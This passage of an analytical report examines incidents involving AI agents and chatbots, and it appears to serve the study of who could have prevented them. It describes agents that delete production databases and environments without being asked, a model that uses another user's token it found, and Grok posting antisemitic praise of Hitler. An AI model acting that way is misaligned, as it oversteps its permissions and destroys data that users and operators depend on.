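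| Backups in the volume they protected | Railway for the design, PocketOS for any extra copy | A scheduled copy with another provider: hours, plus storage fees | Railway now delays the deletion of backups too |
| Weak rules and approvals for the agent | PocketOS and Cursor | Manual approval of terminal commands: minutes, plus regular interruptions | Nothing announced |
| A model inclined to take tokens | Anthropic | Further training: probably months | Nothing announced about this case |
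| More than 30 hours without an answer on recovery | Railway | A procedure for checking offsite copies: days | Nothing announced |

Crane defends storing the token by saying he did not know how much access it gave and that Railway did not warn him when he created it. He could have found out, because by 2024 Railway's *Use the Public API* explained that a personal token, as the company then called it, had access to all of a user's resources. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, another customer, jjao, had not realised that workspace tokens and account tokens were different, and solved the problem by switching to the broader one.

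Railway also had warnings. Before the incident, customers asked about read-only tokens in a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, and one wanted them for work with AI agents. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's chief executive, Cooper, apparently did not know about this gap, because when Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Cooper answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

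Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Requiring the volume's name to be typed into a box would not be enough, because an agent trying to delete the volume can do that too. Delaying the deletion works regardless of who requested it or what they believed, provided that somebody notices within 48 hours.

However, the delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent that empties tables through the database, as Replit's did, would not trigger the delay.

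Railway's *Backups* also warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The data survived because Railway kept separate disaster copies offsite. According to Abdelwahab, the API request set off a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, although the recovery itself took half an hour. If Railway's staff had checked the offsite copies on Friday afternoon, the rental companies would probably have had their records on Saturday morning. Most of the harm to them came from Railway's slow response, which had nothing to do with the model.

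### The agent's rules and the model's habits

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted two of its rules: never guess, and never run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. Crane writes that these rules match Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. The agent's explanation is as weak a guide to its reasons as the Replit agent's was, but the wording of the rules is useful evidence. The second rule covers only git commands, and the deletion was not one. Most human programmers would understand that a ban on destroying code history also applies to the customer database, but the model had to infer this because the rule doesn't state it.

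Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. Cursor does not seem to have commented publicly on the case, so this account relies on its forum replies about other deletions. After michaelbarton (2025) reported lost files in *An option to prevent cursor being allowed to delete at random*, the reply named Auto-Run as the setting with the most effect, which lets users approve each command, allow only listed commands or allow everything. In another thread, *Critical incident*, Cursor said that with Auto-Run on, the agent runs destructive commands without confirmation, and that the product's file protection does not cover terminal commands. The request to Railway was a terminal command, so either PocketOS had let such commands run without approval or somebody approved this one, and the public record does not show which.

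Anthropic knew the model could behave this way. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes the model as "at times overly agentic or eager" in coding work and gives examples from use inside the company. In one, the model was asked to submit a code change to GitHub but wasn't logged in. It searched for a token, found one that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another session, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to post in a public channel from its user's account. It sent the message with curl, the command-line program that the PocketOS agent also used about ten weeks later.

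In the model's favour, the card also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was more cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. Anthropic found that better prompting reduced some of the excess initiative in coding, and it changed its own product, Claude Code, accordingly. Cursor is a separate product with its own system prompt, so PocketOS would have benefited only if Cursor had made a similar change.

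### Scoring the PocketOS case

Flawed learned generalisation is the best label. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and a competent model would normally report a mismatched credential or ask about it. The developer had also recorded the same behaviour as a defect. Nobody has published a rerun of the session with other models, so the claim that a different model would not have deleted the database remains a judgement.

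The case for a software fault is weaker than it looks, because the API did what Railway's documentation described, and an employee had confirmed this behavior eleven days earlier. Cooper nevertheless thought the deletion should have been impossible. The misleading display of the backups is a better candidate for a software fault, but it prolonged the outage rather than causing the deletion.

The label predicts that Anthropic could most easily have prevented the deletion. The scoring rule ranks changes to settings as the easiest measures, so it picks PocketOS, which could have moved the token or required approval for terminal commands. As in the Replit case, this is harsh on the customer, because Railway could protect all its customers at once by applying a delay it already used elsewhere, and it needed at most four days to do so. Either company is a reasonable answer, but neither is Anthropic,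 so the case counts as a miss for the label.

A second label, flawed specification, is hard to justify. The argument for it is that the rule about git was too narrow, but there was also a general rule against guessing, and an agent that checked first would have found that the volume held live data. If the label were added, it would lead to whoever wrote the git rule. The score would rise to partial if PocketOS wrote it and remain a miss if Cursor did.

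### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, customers in parts of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their AWS spending, for about 13 hours. The Financial Times made the incident public two months later in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

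Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier one involved another Amazon assistant, Q Developer.

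Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and adding that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It says it has added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements are compatible if the second incident disrupted only internal work.

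Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The employees do not deny that the engineer had too much access, and their remarks about permissions and missing approval suggest the same problem. Both accounts can therefore be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and a misconfigured role may have let it do so. If either condition had been absent, Cost Explorer would have stayed up.

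The accounts do give different origins. If the agent chose badly, the label is flawed learned generalisation, which predicts that the developer of the model inside Kiro could have prevented the outage. If someone misconfigured a role, the label is software fault, which covers settings as well as code, and the predicted party is whoever maintained the role. The employees' account of permissions also raises the possibility that AWS deliberately gave its agents all of their operators' permissions, in which case the role was configured as intended.

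### What would settle the Kiro dispute

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The history of the engineer's role would show whether its permissions differed from what AWS had meant to grant. Without that history, nobody outside Amazon can tell who expected narrower permissions or whether anyone had written that expectation down.

The session log would show what the engineer asked for and what information Kiro had about the environment. Deleting and recreating an environment is sometimes a sensible repair, especially if it holds no unique data and no customer depends on it. If Kiro's information gave good reason to believe this was such a case, its choice was not defective. Investigators could also rerun Kiro several times from the moment before the deletion, and give the same material to other models and to experienced engineers. If most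 of them also chose to delete the environment, the label of flawed learned generalisation would not fit.

The log would also resolve an odd point in Amazon's explanation. Amazon said that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". Excess permissions can explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody stopped it at the authorisation prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion or switched the prompt off, or Kiro may have failed to show it. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the AI work "without intervention" weakly suggests that they had switched the prompt off.

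None of these records is public. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never released its internal postmortem. Amazon disputes the press account and holds all the evidence that could confirm or refute it.

The score is provisional. The easiest preventive measure was a narrower role or a second approval, and AWS controlled both as the organisation deploying the agent. Amazon's label would be a hit because it points to AWS, while the label implied by the press account would be a miss because it points to the model's developer. The public evidence can't rule out either label, so the case gets both and a partial score.

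### Who benefits from each label

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and prospective customers have a reason to hesitate if the outage was an AI error. If it was a user error, they can expect to avoid a similar outage by configuring access properly, and to be blamed if they don't. The classification has less effect on who bears the loss within Amazon, because the same company built the agent, ran the service and employed the engineer.

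The employees had interests too. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking them closely, but some doubted that the tools were worth the risk. An outage caused by AI supports their side, and it makes a better newspaper story than one caused by a misconfigured role.

The same pattern appears at PocketOS, with more parties. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which put both the AI and the blame on the customer's side. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup architecture. He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article and blamed Railway's poor design for his own storage of the token. The OECD has no stake in the case, but its automated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is no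 more informative. It attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", an explanation that leaves out the token and the missing delay.

A party's label for a failure can be correct even when it serves that party's interests, but admissions against interest are better evidence. Railway admitted that its process steered users towards overly powerful tokens and that its API lacked the dashboard's delay. Crane admitted that the token was in a file the agent could read. Amazon's admission that an engineer had more access than expected is weaker evidence because it also supports Amazon's preferred explanation.

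Amazon may separate the causes of outages less clearly internally than in its public statement. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note for engineers in the company's retail business after several outages there. The contributing factors listed in the note included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Those were different outages in a different division, so the note does not establish what happened to Cost Explorer. It does show that Amazon's engineers can cite both AI and missing safeguards when they discuss causes internally.

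### Where excess permission fits

The four origins cover a broad permission that someone grants by accident, but not one granted on purpose. PocketOS falls in between. Railway meant its account tokens to have broad permissions, but Crane meant to create a token for managing domains and got one that could delete his company's data. The token worked as Railway intended, so it counts as misconfigured from the day Crane created it only if we go by his intention.

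Excess permissions do not belong under flawed specification, because a permission allows an action without instructing the agent to take it. If an office manager has a key to every room and reads a colleague's private letters, nobody would say that giving them the key was a bad instruction. An access policy is a set of rules about what the agent may do, and a policy that allows too much does leave out something important. But classifying that omission as flawed specification would obscure the difference between an agent that followed poor instructions and one that ignored good ones.

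Another option is to add excess permission as a fifth origin. Every harmful action by an agent requires some permission, so the replacement test alone would give the new label to almost every incident. The label would need a further condition, for instance that the permission exceeded what the task required and that a narrower one was available. The Kiro role seems to meet both parts, if Amazon's account is accurate. Crane's token clearly exceeded what the task required, but Railway offered no token limited to domain changes.

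Whether a permission is excessive also depends on who holds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly deleting an environment costs a firm $100,000, and that a second person's approval costs $30 in working time per repair and catches every mistake. If a human engineer deletes the wrong environment once in 10,000 repairs, the expected loss is $10 per repair, which is less than approval costs. If an agent does so once in 500 repairs, the expected loss is $200 per repair, and approval is worth paying for. A role that was reasonable for the engineer therefore becomes excessive when the engineer passes it to an agent, even though it grants the same permissions.

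Amazon argued that any tool could have caused the outage. People can make such mistakes too, as the 13 April deletion on Railway confirms, since the report on it mentions no agent. But Amazon's argument is weak because it shows only that the same failure is possible by hand, and the case for extra precautions depends on how often it happens. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Abdelwahab writes more candidly that people know why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He says this strains the assumptions on which Railway built its API.

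A fifth label would also make the test of labels too easy. It would predict the party that granted the permission, and that prediction would count as correct in most cases because the scoring rule ranks changes to settings as the least burdensome measures. It is better to keep the four origins as answers to why the agent attempted the action, and to record separately how much damage its access allowed. In Judge Hand's terms, the model's habits mostly affect the probability P, and the agent's permissions mostly affect the loss L. Anthropic can lower P for everyone who uses its model, but whoever issues the tokens, sets the roles and stores the backups controls L.

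Narrower permissions cannot always reduce L, because some tasks need dangerous powers. An agent that repairs cloud environments may sometimes have to delete one, and an agent that manages storage must be able to delete volumes. In these cases a firm can make mistakes reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. But a delay protects data better than it protects a running service. Even if AWS had had two days to undo Kiro's deletion, Cost Explorer might still have been offline until somebody noticed and restored the environment.

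## Flawed instructions: Grok's system prompt and a Terraform deletion

The agents at Replit and PocketOS had rules against what they did. In two other incidents, the instructions contributed to the failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X after a software update restored old lines to its instructions. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the servers and database of an online course platform during a job that its user had set up against the agent's advice. Both cases could be labeled flawed specification, but xAI wrote Grok's instructions, while a customer wrote Claude Code's.

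### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Grok has its own account on X. When a user tags it in a thread, it reads the posts and publishes a reply that nobody checks first, which makes it a simple agent. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* lists X's users, the Jewish community and the general public as harmed. xAI switched off the replies that afternoon and removed some of the posts.

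Outsiders first suspected xAI's published system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) quotes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told the magazine that a new prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

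Late on 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated "an upstream code path", software that prepares text before the model receives it. The update added instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted, and they stayed active for 16 hours.

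xAI then looked for the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts one at a time and testing again. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One described Grok as telling it like it is and being unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply just like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread.

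The company deleted the added instructions and the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and promised to publish the new prompt. It also reran the threads that had triggered Grok's failure and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

### A software fault that delivered a bad specification

On xAI's account, "software fault" is the clearest label, because the company had retired the lines and its code put them back. If the code had worked as intended, the model would not have received them.

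The lines were also a flawed specification. If they had been sensibly worded, their return would have been only a nuisance. But one line told a public bot to match the tone of any post it answered, and whoever wrote it could have foreseen that the bot would eventually answer a Nazi's post in the same tone. Fixing either the code or the wording would have prevented the harm xAI describes.

Because the instructions were old, Grok had presumably run on them before. xAI has not explained when it used them, why it retired them or how Grok behaved at the time. If Grok behaved acceptably, the old instructions were not enough to cause the posts. Something newer must have contributed, and the new permission to be politically incorrect is an obvious candidate. The Decoder reports that xAI removed this permission from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use, after the antisemitic posts, although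 xAI didn't blame it in its statement. The prompt for the next model, Grok 4, contained a similar permission.

The model itself may have been at fault too. Most people given those three lines as instructions would write blunt, chatty posts, and very few would praise Hitler. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called xAI's explanation "easily falsified" because Grok had started some of the hateful content without provocation. This is a serious objection to the idea that Grok merely echoed extremists, but a weaker objection to blaming the line about giving offence, which could affect Grok's posts even with no extremist in the thread.

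Musk also pointed to the model. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This was awkward for the model's owner to admit, though he promised in the same post that the next foundation model would be much better. In its official statement, xAI separated the fault from the model, but it had a strong reason to protect the model's reputation because it was launching Grok 4 that week.

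xAI's ablations cannot settle this, even if the company ran them well. They compare one model with and without certain lines, so they can show that the lines mattered. To find out whether the model was defective, somebody would have to give the same lines and threads to other competent models. The lines are public, so anyone could run a rough version of this test, but nobody seems to have published one.

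Some indirect evidence suggests that prompts and training both matter. The Decoder reports that *The New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that xAI's changes, most of them simple edits to the prompt, had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July. On social topics such as abortion, Grok still leaned left. A short instruction can therefore change a model's answers substantially, but the size of the change depends on what the model has learned. The record best supports the labels software fault and flawed specification, and flawed learned generalisation remains plausible.

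### When one company owns every layer

The choice among these labels doesn't change who could have prevented the posts. xAI trained the model, wrote the prompt, maintained the code and ran the account. It also owned X, so even if we take Musk's claim of manipulation seriously and call the incident an adversarial compromise, xAI controlled the channel the manipulators used. The AI Incident Database entry names xAI as both developer and deployer, and also lists Grok itself as a deployer.

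The case therefore counts as a hit under the scoring rule, but it is uninformative because an investigator who picked a label at random would have scored the same.

The labels do separate the roles inside the company. A software fault points to whoever maintained the upstream code, a flawed specification to whoever wrote the lines, and a flawed generalisation to the training team. The easiest preventive measure was probably an automatic check by the code's maintainers, before each release, that the text reaching the model matched the approved prompt. A request to the author of the lines would not have helped, because xAI had already retired those lines.

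xAI had good reason to build such a check. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that somebody had circumvented the code review for prompt changes. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

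None of the three promises prevented the July posts. The old lines arrived through a code update, which a review of prompt edits may not have covered. Publishing the prompt did not help outsiders find the cause either, because the lines were apparently missing from the published version, and people who read it blamed a different sentence. As for the monitoring, xAI wrote that it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, but it did not switch Grok off until 3:13 p.m. Stopping the replies three hours earlier would have avoided some of the harm, wherever the failure originated.

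Common ownership prevents the tragedy of common safety, in which each party leaves precautions to another, because the departments share a budget. But a company that pays for every precaution still spends too little on them if most of the harm falls on others, and the people Grok insulted had no contract with xAI under which they could recover compensation.

It also leaves less evidence, because no second company can confirm or dispute xAI's account the way Railway could with PocketOS's. Outsiders can read Grok's posts, but only xAI has the full text the model received and the ablation results.

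The posts alone would not identify the origin, because Grok soon produced the word "MechaHitler" again for a different reason. Shortly after the incident, Grok 4 began giving it as its surname. According to Willison, xAI explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the meme about its predecessor.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club is a community for people who work with data, and more than 100,000 people have signed up for its free courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, ran the course platform on AWS and managed it with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. A state file records what Terraform has built. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match the description, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything listed in the state file.

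In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recounts moving a second project's website to AWS on the evening of 26 February 2026. Claude Code tried to persuade him to keep the two projects separate, but he told it to add the new site to the existing Terraform setup because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He was using a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the whole course platform as not yet built. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent started creating them while he was still taking this in, because he was running it in a mode that skips requests for permission. He stopped it and told it to find the duplicates and delete only those.

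While the agent worked through the duplicates, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and, without his noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. After some deletions failed, the agent said it would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler".

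That reasoning was sound for the state file the agent had just replaced, which recorded the duplicates, but the old file now in its place recorded the course platform. At about 11 pm the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and servers, along with every automatic backup he could see.

Grigorev bought a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got an answer within 40 minutes. AWS had kept a copy of the database that did not appear in his account. Restoring it took a day, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. In the end he lost a day of service, although OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes him as losing two and a half years of data.

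He then moved the state file to shared storage, so that he could use it from any computer, and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest one and runs a query on it to check that it works. He took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands. The agent now writes the plan, and he reads it and runs it himself. He also gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had originally suggested.

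### Which instruction was flawed

Accounts of this deletion differ on its cause. Grigorev's post on X, reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, made the agent the subject of the sentence, while his postmortem states, "This incident was my fault". The OECD entry attributes the deletion to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

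The magazine's explanation is partly right. Grigorev believed his state file was in shared storage when it was only on his old computer, and an accidental setting like that can count as a software fault. Without that mistake, there would have been no duplicates to clean up. But the file was no longer missing when the agent deleted the platform. If it had stayed on the old computer, "terraform destroy" would have removed the duplicates and left the courses running.

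The flaw was in Grigorev's order to put both projects into one Terraform setup. With a separate project, the plan would have contained only the new site, and he would have had no reason to give the agent the old site's records. He could have seen this at the time, because the agent had recommended keeping the projects separate. The order therefore meets both parts of the test for a flawed specification. His later order to clean up is hard to fault. In the interview, he says he told the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first.

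The agent also acted poorly. It had instructions not to harm production and had just installed a file describing existing infrastructure, yet it ran the most destructive command available without first listing what it would remove. Grigorev says he would never have run that command by hand, because he knows exactly what it does. A second label, flawed learned generalisation, therefore seems fair.

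It rests on thinner evidence than the first. The postmortem, which he published within about two weeks of the deletion, mentions his instruction to delete only duplicates but not his demand to see a list, which comes from the later interview. He has no obvious motive to invent the demand, since he takes the blame in both accounts, but people tend to remember their own part in such events more favorably as time passes.

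The accounts also differ slightly about the last step. According to the postmortem, he did not stop the agent from running the command. According to the interview, the agent suggested it and he thought it made sense. If he agreed, the agent drafted the final instruction and he accepted it in place of his earlier, better one. Users routinely accept instructions that agents draft, mostly without harm, but this makes it harder to establish whose instruction it was.

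### The missing conversation

Rerunning the incident with other models could show whether the agent's conduct was unusual. Wang and colleagues, who also rebuilt the Replit deletion, recreated the Terraform deletion in two versions. The first used a real command line and an old state file. They tested GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in both its maker's coding product and a plain test harness, and none of the 12 sessions caused harm. The second version simulated a cloud account. No model repeated the deletion there, even after the researchers tried older and weaker models and revised the set-up as far as the reports allowed.

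The sessions don't show that a different model would have saved the platform, so they don't strengthen the case against the original one. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the reports, which describe the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output before it.

Claude Code ran "terraform destroy" after an hour of work in the same session. It had created resources by mistake, been told to delete them, removed many of them one at a time, failed to remove some others, and received an archive from Grigorev, who wanted the job finished. Each step made the command look more natural. A model that encounters an old state file in a fresh session lacks this history and may well be more careful. Grigorev's postmortem is among the most candid in this field, but it quotes only a few lines of the exchange and omits his exact words about the archive. Without them, we can't tell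 whether the agent ignored an instruction to use the file only for comparison or had to guess its purpose because he gave only its location.

If the four set-ups count as one sample, twelve sessions without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 24%. Wang and colleagues also warn that a failed replication does not show that a report is false, and nobody disputes that this deletion happened.

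When Wang and colleagues' sessions did end in harm, the instructions were often part of the cause. They took 208 harmful sessions from across their incidents, returned to the first harmful step, made a single edit and let the model choose again. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure the task applied, at least halved the harm. This makes it plausible that the wording of a request matters in cases like Grigorev's, though the experiment can't show that it mattered in his.

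### Scoring the DataTalks.Club case

Grigorev could have taken nearly all the cheap measures himself. Deletion protection and the mode that skipped permission requests were both settings he could change. A separate project would have cost $60 to $120 a year. If he had valued the course records at $20,000, an invented figure, even $120 a year would have been worth paying to cut the yearly chance of losing them by more than 0.6 percentage points. He teaches Terraform, and the agent had warned him, so the requirement of prior knowledge is easier to meet in his case than in Lemkin's or Crane's.

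Anthropic, which makes both the model and the harness, could also have made Claude Code ask before running a command like "terraform destroy", even when the user has turned off other permission requests. AWS could have kept the backups visible after the database was deleted. Grigorev had not known that they would disappear with it, and he questions that design. Both fixes require changing a product, so they rank behind changing a setting.

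The Terraform deletion counts as a partial match because only one of its two labels points to the party that could have prevented it most easily. That label, flawed specification, points to Grigorev, while the other, flawed learned generalisation, points to Anthropic. An investigator who trusted only the postmortem might drop the second label and count the case as a full match.

### One label, many authors

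The label "flawed specification" applies to both cases, but the person or company that could have prevented the failure was xAI in the Grok case and a man saving a few dollars a month in the Terraform case. The label doesn't distinguish between them because it describes a defect in the text an agent works from, and several people write that text.

| Part of the specification | Replit | PocketOS | Grok | DataTalks.Club |
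|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Anthropic | Anthropic | xAI | Anthropic |
| System prompt | Replit | Cursor | xAI | Anthropic |
| Rules and requests from users | Lemkin | PocketOS | Users of X | Grigorev |

This table lists eight different parties, and a flaw in any cell would get the same label. A ninth party would be someone who writes a safety test and forgets to state which systems the agent may touch. The scoring rule handles this by predicting "whoever wrote the instruction". That is generous to the label, because an investigator must first find out which text was defective and who wrote it, and by then they hardly need the label. If the rule had always predicted the user, as the word "instructions" might suggest, DataTalks.Club would score the same and Grok would be a miss.

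The parts also interact. A training objective that rewards finished tasks can make a vague request dangerous, and a system prompt can give other people some control over the agent. Because Grok's old system prompt told it to reflect the tone of each post, every stranger in a thread could partly instruct the bot, and xAI could not review what they wrote.

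## Software faults that looked like model failures: Claude Code and OpenClaw

In the Grok case, a fault in xAI's code looked to the public like a change in the chatbot's character. Anthropic has described similar confusion in two postmortems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to Anthropic's coding agent in March and April 2026. Both times, many users concluded that the model itself had got worse.

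Users lost working time and some of their paid usage in these episodes, but Claude deleted nothing, so the episodes only just qualify as incidents. They are useful because Anthropic had the code and logs and could undo each change, which let it test explanations that outsiders could only guess at. There is much less evidence about an incident in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's email, apparently after losing her instruction not to.

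### Six changes and their symptoms

| Change | Active | Share affected | What users noticed | How engineers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once | Runs of poor answers | Investigating user reports |
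| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Investigating user reports |
| Compiler bug | 26 August to 4 September 2025 for Claude Haiku 3.5, to 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | Not published | The same prompt worked once and failed the next time | Effects in Haiku 3.5, then matching user reports about Opus 3 |
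| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not published, but most users kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | User complaints |
| Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not published | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | More than a week of investigation |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not published | Worse code | Removing prompt lines one at a time |

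The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could process a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made this far more common. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. At the peak, 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service went to the wrong servers.

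A bug that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. If 0.8% of requests were sent to the wrong server at random, a user who sent 100 requests would have a 55% chance of hitting the bug. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request reached a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore had no trouble while others got repeated bad answers, and their reports contradicted each other.

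The output corruption came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context.

The compiler bug surfaced when Anthropic removed a workaround for a different problem. To write the next token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software discards the unlikely ones before choosing. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new code that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which engineers thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding the bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.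 This bug made a fast method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the bug was a dormant fault that the repair activated.

The 2026 changes were all in Claude Code and related products. Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at the medium setting, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message in the product.

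The second change in 2026 concerned memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to reduce the cost of resuming it. Because of a bug, the code kept clearing it at every later turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of its reasons. The clearing also stopped requests from using the cache that makes repeated requests cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

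Anthropic added the length limits because Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests with and without individual lines of the prompt, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

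### Why users suspected the model

People who use Claude Code see the model's name and the work it produces, but not the routing rules, the compiler or most of what the harness puts into the model's input. Tessl's *Anthropic postmortem shows how small changes compounded into Claude Code failure* (2026) quotes a user who noticed a sharp drop in quality although nothing had changed "at my end". This was good evidence against a fault in the user's own set-up, but it didn't show whether the fault was in the model or in the software Anthropic had wrapped around it. Users would expect a weaker model to be forgetful and make odd choices too. People had raised similar suspicions about other companies' models before, and The Decoder recalls complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

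Customers who complained that Anthropic had turned down the quality on purpose were partly right. The model had not changed, and Anthropic wrote in the 2026 postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. But when the company changed the product's default, it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in exchange for speed.

With better data, people outside Anthropic could document the symptoms but not identify their cause. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. In these sessions, Claude Code shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away, and it reasoned less. InfoQ considers the symptoms close to those Anthropic later explained in its postmortem, which does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. A lower effort setting, lost reasoning or a worse model could each have produced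 the shift, and an auditor could not tell which from the session files alone.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

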